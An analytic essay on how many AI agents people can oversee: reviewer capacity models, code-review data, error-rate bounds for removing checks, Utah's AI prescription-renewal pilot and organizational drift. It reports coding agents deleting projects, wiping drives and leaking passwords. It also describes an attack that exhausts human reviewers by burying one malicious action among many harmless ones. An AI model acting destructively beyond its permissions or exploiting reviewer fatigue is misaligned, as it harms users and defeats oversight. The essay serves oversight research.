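Public accident reports show the damage agents can do when review fails outside a laboratory. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that had misused their access to files or could be made to do so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Agents had overwritten source code, wiped whole drives and leaked passwords.

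Poor user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, a prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. Even an experienced and attentive reviewer can't judge effects that the prompt doesn't show, so the failures in these 31 cases are evidence of neither calibration nor complacency.

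One case resembles giving an agent more autonomy in stages. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The user had a good reason to do this, but the protection stayed off for the next job, and the agent deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show whether people who use auto-approve have more accidents, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without one. They also don't show how experienced the users were. They do show a limit to active monitoring. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, 83% had noticed it at once, although people are more likely to report damage they have noticed. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved files or secrets the user could not fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

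## How many agents can one person oversee?

How many agents one person can oversee depends mainly on how long she needs to review their work, and much less on how long they can run without her. A company can start another agent in seconds, but its reviewers have limited hours. When agents produce more than people can review, the company has to find more reviewers, delay the work, let some of it through unread, or have people read faster. A software company that researchers followed from 2024 to 2026 did all four.

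### Fan-out

Robotics researchers met this problem when one operator began to control several robots. They call the number of robots a person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to measure how much of a user's attention a robot takes up. Applied to AI agents, it is roughly:

fan-out = time an agent can run unattended ÷ time each intervention takes + 1

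Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes, and an engineer then needs five minutes to review the result and set the next task. While that agent works, she has time for four others, so her fan-out is five. The table compares this agent with three variations.

| Agent and reviewer | Runs alone | Review takes | Fan-out | Reviews in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20 min | 5 min | 5 | 96 |
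| Takes on longer tasks | 60 min | 20 min | 4 | 24 |
| Does the original tasks faster | 10 min | 5 min | 3 | 96 |
| Original agent, reviewer skims | 20 min | 1 min | 21 | 480 |

The second agent runs three times as long as the first, but its results take four times as long to review, so the engineer can oversee fewer agents and her day covers 24 hours of agents' work instead of 32. The third agent also lowers her fan-out, but she still reviews 96 results a day. Her reviewing time sets the limit in both cases.

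In the last row, the engineer raises her fan-out from 5 to 21 by skimming, but the formula doesn't count the errors she now misses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that this loss can be large. Eighty volunteers each approved or rejected 12 actions by an agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a short description took a median of 16 seconds per action and approved 55% of the unsafe ones. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a summary linking the action to earlier steps took 33 seconds and approved 24%. At those speeds, a reviewer covers about 220 actions an hour with the first display and about 108 with the second.

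It is hard to know how long an agent can safely run unattended. According to Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of Claude Code use, the median session lasted one minute and the longest 0.1% lasted more than an hour and a half. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. A long run therefore shows that users left the agent alone, but not that this was safe.

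Fan-out is an optimistic estimate even when both times are accurate. If the engineer needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, her interventions take eight minutes and her fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5. The formula also treats agents as independent. When a shared database fails, all five may need her at once, and the last waits 20 minutes while she deals with the others. An agent that doesn't wait for approval could do damage in that time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents.

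A reviewer needs some spare time to avoid this. In a simulation of teams controlling robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Queueing theory gives one reason. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the average wait is:

average review time × share of time the reviewer is busy ÷ share of time she is free

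The refund reviewer receives 25 requests an hour. If she spends 2.3 minutes on each, she is busy 96% of the time, and a request waits 53 minutes on average. If she spends 18 seconds less on each, or two minutes, she is busy 83% of the time, and the average wait falls by about 80%, to ten minutes.

### A reviewer who tires

Fan-out treats the hundredth review of the day like the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who gets worse as she works. An automated guard scores each proposed action for risk, allows those below a threshold and refers the rest to her. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

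catch rate = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), kept between 0.2 and 1

Each referral gives the reviewer a chance to catch a dangerous action, but it also leaves her more tired for the next referral. The table applies Turan's formula to a hypothetical day when an agent proposes 125 actions, including ten dangerous ones spaced evenly. The reviewer's capacity is 25, so she reaches the minimum at her 65th review.

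| What the guard does | Actions referred | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers everything | 125 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Allows 60 actions, all harmless | 65 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Allows 60 actions, 2 of them dangerous | 65 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Allows 60 actions, 4 of them dangerous | 65 | 6 | 4.5 |

The reviewer catches more dangerous actions when the guard allows harmless ones without referring them to her, even if it wrongly allows two dangerous ones. If it wrongly allows four, the company would do better to refer everything. A guard that picked 60 actions to allow at random would let through about five dangerous ones, and she would catch only 3.9 in all. Fatigue alone therefore doesn't justify fewer referrals. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five of the dangerous actions she sees, so referring fewer actions helps only if the guard is good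 at recognizing harmless ones.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard referred everything. The best share to refer was also 64% with a capacity of 10, and 72% with a capacity of 50.

A company shouldn't adopt these percentages as targets. Turan labeled 66% of the actions as needing approval or blocking, so it was reasonable for the guard to refer about two-thirds of them. In the refund shop, where 2% of proposals are wrong, the best share to refer could be far lower if the guard were accurate.

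The results also come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose how quickly the simulated reviewer tires, gave it no breaks and assumed it makes no mistakes when fresh. In Anthropic's trial, testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If real reviewers miss that many from the start, a company may gain more by improving the information they see than by reducing their fatigue. Turan calls the result a product of the model's assumptions and proposes a study with real reviewers.

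An attacker could exhaust the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When the guard referred 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

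### How often an agent should ask

An agent can also save its user's time by asking for a check at the right moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled one person overseeing one agent through a multi-step task. Each check takes time, but an unnoticed mistake can spoil later steps, which the agent then has to redo. They first watched eight people use agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

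The model compares the possible points for the next check. For each, it adds the time the check takes to the expected time to find and repair a mistake, weighted by the chance that the first mistake happened at each step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the shortest expected total time.

A simplified calculation uses one shopping task from the experiment, which had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right and taking 20 seconds to redo. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is 41%. If the user finds it after step four, the last four steps won't have to be redone, which saves 80 seconds. A check at that point therefore saves about 33 seconds on average (0.41 × 80) and is worth making if it takes less time than that. If each step were 99% reliable, the expected saving would fall to three seconds, and the check would rarely be worthwhile.

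Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's schedule, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the schedule to a single check at the end.

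The test measured time and preference, and six of each person's seven trials contained a planted mistake, so it provides little evidence about how people check an agent that is usually right. The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong and that a user who checks always recognizes a mistake. But participants in the preliminary study missed an error in five of the 40 trials.

The most important limit of Zhou and colleagues' approach is that it accounts only for time, so a reliable step gets few checks whether it adds a mug to a shopping cart or permanently deletes a customer's records. They recognize this and suggest that future versions account for more than time and require checks before high-stakes actions.

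### What happened to code review

Software development provides the best measurements of how companies cope when agents produce more than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in April 2026, when AI tools were writing most of the code.

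The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume to give approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

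| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered many of these, since the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Most of the extra reviews by each human reviewer were approvals without a comment, while the number of commented reviews per reviewer stayed at about three a month. Some reviewers who left no comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

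Code quality at the company did not obviously collapse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, although the number of reversals per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times. He and colleagues warn that reversals don't capture every defect or show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company also isn't typical, because it gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects.

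Developers elsewhere also report trouble keeping up with reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At 20 minutes per review, an engineer with eight hours a week can complete 24, however many agents are writing code. Since AI-assisted coding began, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% had found it easier. Respondents also said whether they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often (47%) or less often (19%) than before.

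Developers who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because developers with the most work were the most likely to seek help. AI reviewers can also create work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

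Human review of agents' code became more common in public projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,860 of these projects. In May 2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for code by people. The projects had come to apply their usual rules to agents' work, whereas He's company began with nearly complete review and couldn't sustain it as volume tripled.

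People may review agents' work less carefully as they do more of it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub over seven months. Between their early and late reviews, their approval rate rose from 30% to 37%, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. They wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The study didn't directly measure code quality, so the agents may have improved enough to justify more approvals and fewer comments. Still, one would expect longer waits and fewer comments from reviewers with too much to do.

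Agents sometimes make smaller changes than people do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests changed fewer lines on average. Keeping changes small can shorten each review, but a project may then have more reviews to do.

### When a sample is enough

A company doesn't have to review everything an agent does if the agent takes many similar actions that the company can reverse, because a sample can show whether the agent works. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy in 10% of cases, a random sample of 50 refunds has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of these errors. The shop then loses at most about a week's wrong refunds, and can recover some of the money. The shop needs a separate calculation to decide how large a sample must be before it can safely remove a check.

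The same sample will probably miss a single disastrous payment. If one of the week's 1,000 refunds is wrong by $5,000, the employee has a 5% chance of picking it. If the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, she will find out without a sample, but too late to recover them.

Rare actions are often few enough for people to review every one. If an agent changes the live database twice a month, an engineer who spends 20 minutes on each change needs only eight hours a year. People working on GitHub projects already divide their attention in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some of the agents' work unreviewed, people skipped review for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes.

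To do this, a company has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and people may disagree about that. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the labels agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Some harmful actions also look harmless on their own. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. An employee who samples single actions sees an ordinary file going to an approved recipient, so she needs to sample whole tasks instead.

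Actions that need individual review limit how many agents one person can oversee. Suppose each agent proposes two irreversible changes a day, each change takes 15 minutes to review properly, and an engineer has two hours a day for review. She can review eight changes a day and therefore oversee four agents, even if the agents could run overnight without her.

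## How many clean runs justify the next step?

The number of clean runs a company needs before it removes a check depends on how rare errors have to be. After 250 runs without an error, an agent could still be wrong in up to about 1.2% of cases. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 clean runs. Those figures assume that reviewers catch every error and that the agent's next job is like its last. Usually neither is true, so a company needs more evidence than this, and for some actions it could never collect enough.

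### The rule of three

Suppose the refund reviewer reads 250 refunds and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's true error rate were 2%, the chance of 250 correct refunds in a row would be 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6%, so she can fairly safely rule out that rate. An error rate of 1% would produce the same record 8% of the time, so she can't rule that out.

Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, and rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean record less often than that. After n runs, the highest rate they can't rule out is the p that solves:

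(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But if a shop stops reviewing its 1,000 weekly refunds after 250 clean ones, its record is still compatible with about 12 wrong refunds a week.

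One error in the record raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 runs. The shop also has to decide in advance how many runs it will count, as part of its promotion gate, the condition an agent must meet before a company removes a human check. If the shop instead restarts the count after every error and waits for 250 clean refunds in a row, an agent that is wrong in 2% of cases will eventually pass, after an average of about 7,800 refunds, or eight weeks.

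### Errors nobody noticed

A record contains only the errors that reviewers catch. If they catch a share d of them, the chance that a run produces a recorded error is p × d. The rule of three then limits p × d instead of p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

In Anthropic's trial, paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If d is 13.6%, 250 apparently clean runs are consistent with an error rate of up to about 8.8%. This is only an illustration, because the testers judged a coding agent's commands, and people who review refunds or prescriptions may do much better or worse.

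| Apparently clean runs | Reviewer catches every error | Catches 40% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.75% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.07% |

Careless review also makes the gate easier to pass. An agent that is wrong in 2% of cases and gets one attempt at 250 clean runs has a 1% chance of passing if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, 13% if she catches 40%, and 51% if she catches 13.6%. If the shop lets the agent keep trying, a reviewer who catches 40% will pass it after about 800 refunds on average, in less than a week instead of eight.

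The shop would then remove a check based on a record full of unnoticed errors. To correct for this, it has to measure the catch rate separately, for example by planting errors. The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves. Developers fix the mistakes that reviewers report, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly the kind that reviewers miss.

### What a track record leaves out

The rule of three assumes that every run is an independent trial of the same agent on the same kind of task, but moving to the next stage of autonomy usually changes the agent, the task or both.

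Companies tend to start with easy cases. If disputes over expensive goods make up 2% of the shop's requests, 250 clean runs include about five of them. Five clean runs are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% on such disputes, which the average for all refunds would hide. The 45% comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut fails for very small numbers.

Wider permissions make new errors possible. An agent that only proposes refunds can't pay a customer twice when the payment system is slow to respond, so its record contains no errors of that kind. People may also change their behaviour once human review ends. Fraudsters, for example, have little reason to test a $50 refund limit while an employee reads every claim.

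A new model makes the old record much less useful. At 1,000 refunds a week, the shop needs 30 weeks to collect 30,000 clean runs. If it switches models after 20 weeks, it will have 20,000 for the old model and none for the new one. The old record still gives some grounds for optimism if the new model gets the same cases right, but the shop can't simply add the two records together.

The runs may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the shop's 250 refunds consist of 25 batches of ten nearly identical claims, each batch from a single delayed delivery, they provide little more evidence than 25 independent runs, and the bound is about 12%.

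An error rate also doesn't measure the size of the worst loss. If 1.2% of $20 refunds are wrong, the shop loses an average of 24 cents per refund. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a database each time it changes it, and rebuilding the database would cost $5 million, the average loss is $500 per change. An agent that makes two changes a month would need 1,250 years to complete 30,000 clean runs. For an action like this, the company needs a different kind of protection, such as a backup that the agent can't reach.

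### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published the conditions under which an AI system may renew prescriptions with less and less supervision by doctors. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the launch in January, calling it the first state-approved program of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

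A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system looks up her prescriptions in a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't handle controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

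The three phases appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed even though its title calls it a draft. The last column below applies the rule of three, assuming one renewal per patient, no errors and doctors who miss nothing.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Upper bound on the error rate |
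|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% for both phases together |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | 3–6% for one month with 1,000 renewals |

Some accounts of the pilot describe the first threshold as 250 renewals in each category of drug. The signed agreement counts patients across all drugs combined. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, reads the agreement that way too in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

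The difference matters because the agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins to heart medicines. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would have required 2,250 in total. With only 250 patients across all classes, each class gets 28 on average, so the error rate in a typical class could still be about 10% even if reviewers found no errors. Only five of the drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested all drugs equally often, six or seven of them would have requested one of these five, and the error rate for that class could be more than a third even if all of those renewals were correct.

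The agreement also sets no pass marks for the measures it names for phase one, including how often doctors agree with the AI. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials promised that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but they didn't define how many errors would be too many.

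### What the first results show

Doctronic's evidence before the pilot came from a different task. Its proposal to the state cites a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and the study found no clinical hallucinations (medical claims that the AI made up). By the rule of three, the true hallucination rate could still be as high as 0.6%. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while renewals depend more on how a patient has changed since a doctor last saw them.

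Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information before approving, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to doctors, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

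Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor hesitated over six or seven of these, including about two that neither doctor found appropriate. Those two were not necessarily dangerous, because a doctor may only have wanted a recent blood test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's online update at about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

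Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If the 3% came from 250 recommendations, the true share of inappropriate renewals could be between 5% and 6%, even if the doctors missed none. If they caught only half, it could be about 11%.

The share of errors that the doctors catch is unknown, but there are reasons to think they miss some. Fierce Healthcare mentions second opinions only for renewals that the first doctor didn't approve. Those second opinions can show that the first doctor was too strict, and so raise agreement from 91% to 97%, but they can't show that she approved something she should have questioned. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

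The doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that may be in a patient's full medical record but not in the prescription database, such as falling kidney function, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention any of this, the AI and the doctor may both approve the renewal, which counts as agreement. For these errors, d could be close to zero, and no number of clean runs would expose them.

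The absence of serious incidents is also weak evidence about how the AI would perform alone. In phase one, a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the safety record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the doctor. A third party that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The state believes the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, but requests from honest patients would not show how the system responds to people who lie to it.

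### The doctors' objections

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers objected that they had learned of the program only after it had started, and that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. Without one, they warned, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every decision.

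The state's reply defends phase one well, but the board's clinical objection applies mainly to the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It said evaluators should test whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and warned that reviewing doctors may trust it too much. The college wants independent evidence of safety before Utah lets the AI renew prescriptions autonomously.

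The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals aren't especially careful either. According to its memo, doctors often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. Delays can also harm patients who run out of medicine. The state's slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewing doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other.

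Doctors make mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the AI make none. But to show that the AI is no worse, the state needs to know how often doctors renew prescriptions wrongly, and it concedes in its memo that precise national data on how thoroughly doctors review renewals are limited. How often doctors agree with each other doesn't show how often they are wrong, because two doctors with the same incomplete information can make the same mistake.

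The system may also change between the test and the next phase. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one had referred to a doctor, so the earlier record of approvals wouldn't cover them. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes the caution and isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs to the list once the system has proved safe. Mello warns of such "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, although she considers most of the current drugs low risk.

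Phase two had not begun about seven months after the January launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. In early July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) had reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, and the state can extend it once, by up to 12 more.

Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but both the agreement and the state's April letter require doctors to review every renewal. With 1,000 patients, a 10% sample would leave 900 unreviewed. Even after a perfect phase one, up to 12 of the 1,000 could receive a wrong renewal before a doctor looks at it. If d is 13.6%, up to 88 could.

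### When small steps limit the damage

A company can defend staged escalation by arguing that it doesn't need proof in advance. If each step is small, a mistake does little harm, and the company learns from it before going further. This is a good argument when the company can limit the loss and finds errors before the next step.

The refund shop's $50 limit meets the first condition. With 800 refunds a week and a recorded error rate of 1.2%, the shop would lose at most $480 a week. If its reviewer caught only 40% of errors, the true rate would be 3% and the weekly loss would be at most $1,200, so the limit protects the shop even though the shop's record is misleading.

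The second condition is harder to meet, because removing a check often slows the collection of evidence. While the employee approves every refund, the shop can collect 1,000 reviewed cases in a week. Once it relies on 50 audits every Friday, the same number takes 20 weeks. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent decides correctly, it can usually find out faster by keeping the check a little longer. Reviewing 3,000 refunds would take one employee three weeks. But to learn how customers and fraudsters behave once nobody reviews the small claims, the shop has to take the step, and a low limit makes that experiment affordable.

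Doctors still review every renewal in Utah's phase two, so evidence continues to accumulate. But the review doesn't limit harm in the same way, because a patient may have taken the drug before the doctor objects. This hardly matters for an allergy tablet or a vitamin. While phase one was still under way, the state thought the risk was too high for flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and recommended removing it from the list. It also recommended that patients taking any of three drugs that prevent blood clots see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current lab results on file before each renewal.

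These changes make the steps smaller where a mistake could be most serious. A gate set at 250 patients, regardless of which medications they take, doesn't do this. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, doctors would have to review about 30,000 patients without finding or missing a serious error. That is 24 times as many patients as the first two phases include.

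## Do organizations come to accept missing checks, and do they step back after failures?

Organizations can come to accept missing checks through a series of decisions that each look reasonable, without anyone breaking a rule. They also step back after failures, but in the two best-documented cases, one in spaceflight and one in self-driving cars, they did so only after people had died. One of the two organizations later let its restored checks weaken again. The evidence on AI agents themselves is thinner, although one survey suggests that companies became more cautious during the summer of 2026.

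### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. Each booster joint had two of these rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup in case the first let hot gas through. A presidential commission blamed managers who had overridden their engineers and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

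The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from records in the National Archives that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had been looking for an organization that had violated its rules, and NASA had seemed to fit.

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, considers the first decision to accept O-ring damage the critical one. The engineers had expected no damage, but when a booster came back with some, they analysed it, concluded that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and recommended flying again. Nobody was surprised to find a problem on a new kind of reusable spacecraft, so a problem was not in itself a reason to stop. From then on, the engineers judged new damage against damage they had already accepted.

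Later warnings were easy to misread. Sometimes the engineers found a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and the next few flights came back undamaged. In January 1985, a launch after three nights at around 20°F (−7°C) produced the worst damage so far, but the engineers had no proof that cold was responsible and didn't expect such weather again. By the middle of that year, the rings were eroding on every flight. A new procedure for positioning them had made erosion more likely. The engineers had predicted this, so they took the erosion as a sign that they understood the joint.

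In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan writes that each time the boosters were damaged, the engineers and managers responsible for them first classed the damage as an increased risk, then analysed it and redefined it as acceptable. She thinks they might have stopped if all the damage had appeared at once. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA made its acceptance official by waiving the requirements for the O-rings so that shuttles could fly with minor erosion.

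To catch such mistakes, NASA also had a formal review of risk assessments at four levels of the organization before each launch, although engineers took part only in the lower ones. But Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains that senior reviewers depended on the engineers' analysis, so the review confirmed the engineers' decisions. She calls this structural secrecy: the way the organization passes on information keeps its overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody hides anything. The manager of the refund shop is in the same position if she knows the agent only through the reviewer's log of approvals.

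The shuttle's successful flights made the problem with its booster joints harder to investigate. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", which ended the test period. Engineers could no longer interrupt the schedule to find out why the joints weren't behaving as designed, as long as they had data suggesting that the boosters were safe. A company that declares an agent's pilot finished may also lose the chance to pause and investigate unexpected behavior.

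On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone for two hours. The engineers' hurriedly prepared charts contradicted each other. Some data suggested the rings would hold at 30°F, while other data showed problems at 75°F. NASA's managers attacked the analysis, and four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation during a private break.

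The engineers stayed silent when NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, and Challenger later launched at 36°F. The engineers didn't know that people at the other two sites had expected NASA to cancel the launch, or that the senior NASA manager was already listing whom to call to stop it.

NASA had demanded the same rigorous data for stopping a launch as for going ahead. Vaughan argues, with hindsight, that the engineers' worry should have been enough to stop the launch. A company that uses agents faces a similar choice. If the refund reviewer has a bad feeling about forty similar claims, her manager can let her pause the agent at once or ask her to prove first that something is wrong.

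Vaughan's account draws on an unusually rich record, including more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, but it covers only one case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. The case also complicates the usual definition of normalization of deviance, because NASA followed its procedures while coming to accept equipment that didn't perform as its designers had predicted.

### Drift under cost and workload pressure

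In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gives a more general explanation of why safe practices wear away. He describes work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization fails financially; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers reward the cheaper ones and staff prefer the easier ones, so over time the work moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

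In the refund shop, the manager wants refunds paid faster and the reviewer wants a shorter queue. Both get what they want if the reviewer reads less of each file, though neither has decided to take more risk.

Rasmussen thought that organizations with several layers of protection were especially prone to this, because when one layer fails, the others usually prevent visible harm. Suppose the shop also has fraud software, run by another team, that stops 80% of the wrong refunds the reviewer misses. If the agent makes 20 errors a week and she catches 90% of them, 0.4 a week get through. If her catch rate drops to 40%, 2.4 get through, and the shop may not notice.

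The fraud team then loosens its software because customers complain about delays, and the software now stops only 40% of errors. The team believes the reviewer still catches 90%, so it expects 0.8 more errors a week to get through. Instead, 4.8 more get through, for a total of 7.2. How much the team or the reviewer can safely relax depends on what the other has done, which neither can see from their own work.

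Rasmussen found this pattern in the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in separate parts of the business had made decisions about the ship's design, load, berths and timetable, each trying to save money or time. Together, these decisions left the ship so vulnerable that one ordinary mistake could capsize it. He argued that if someone had prevented that mistake, another would probably have capsized the ship.

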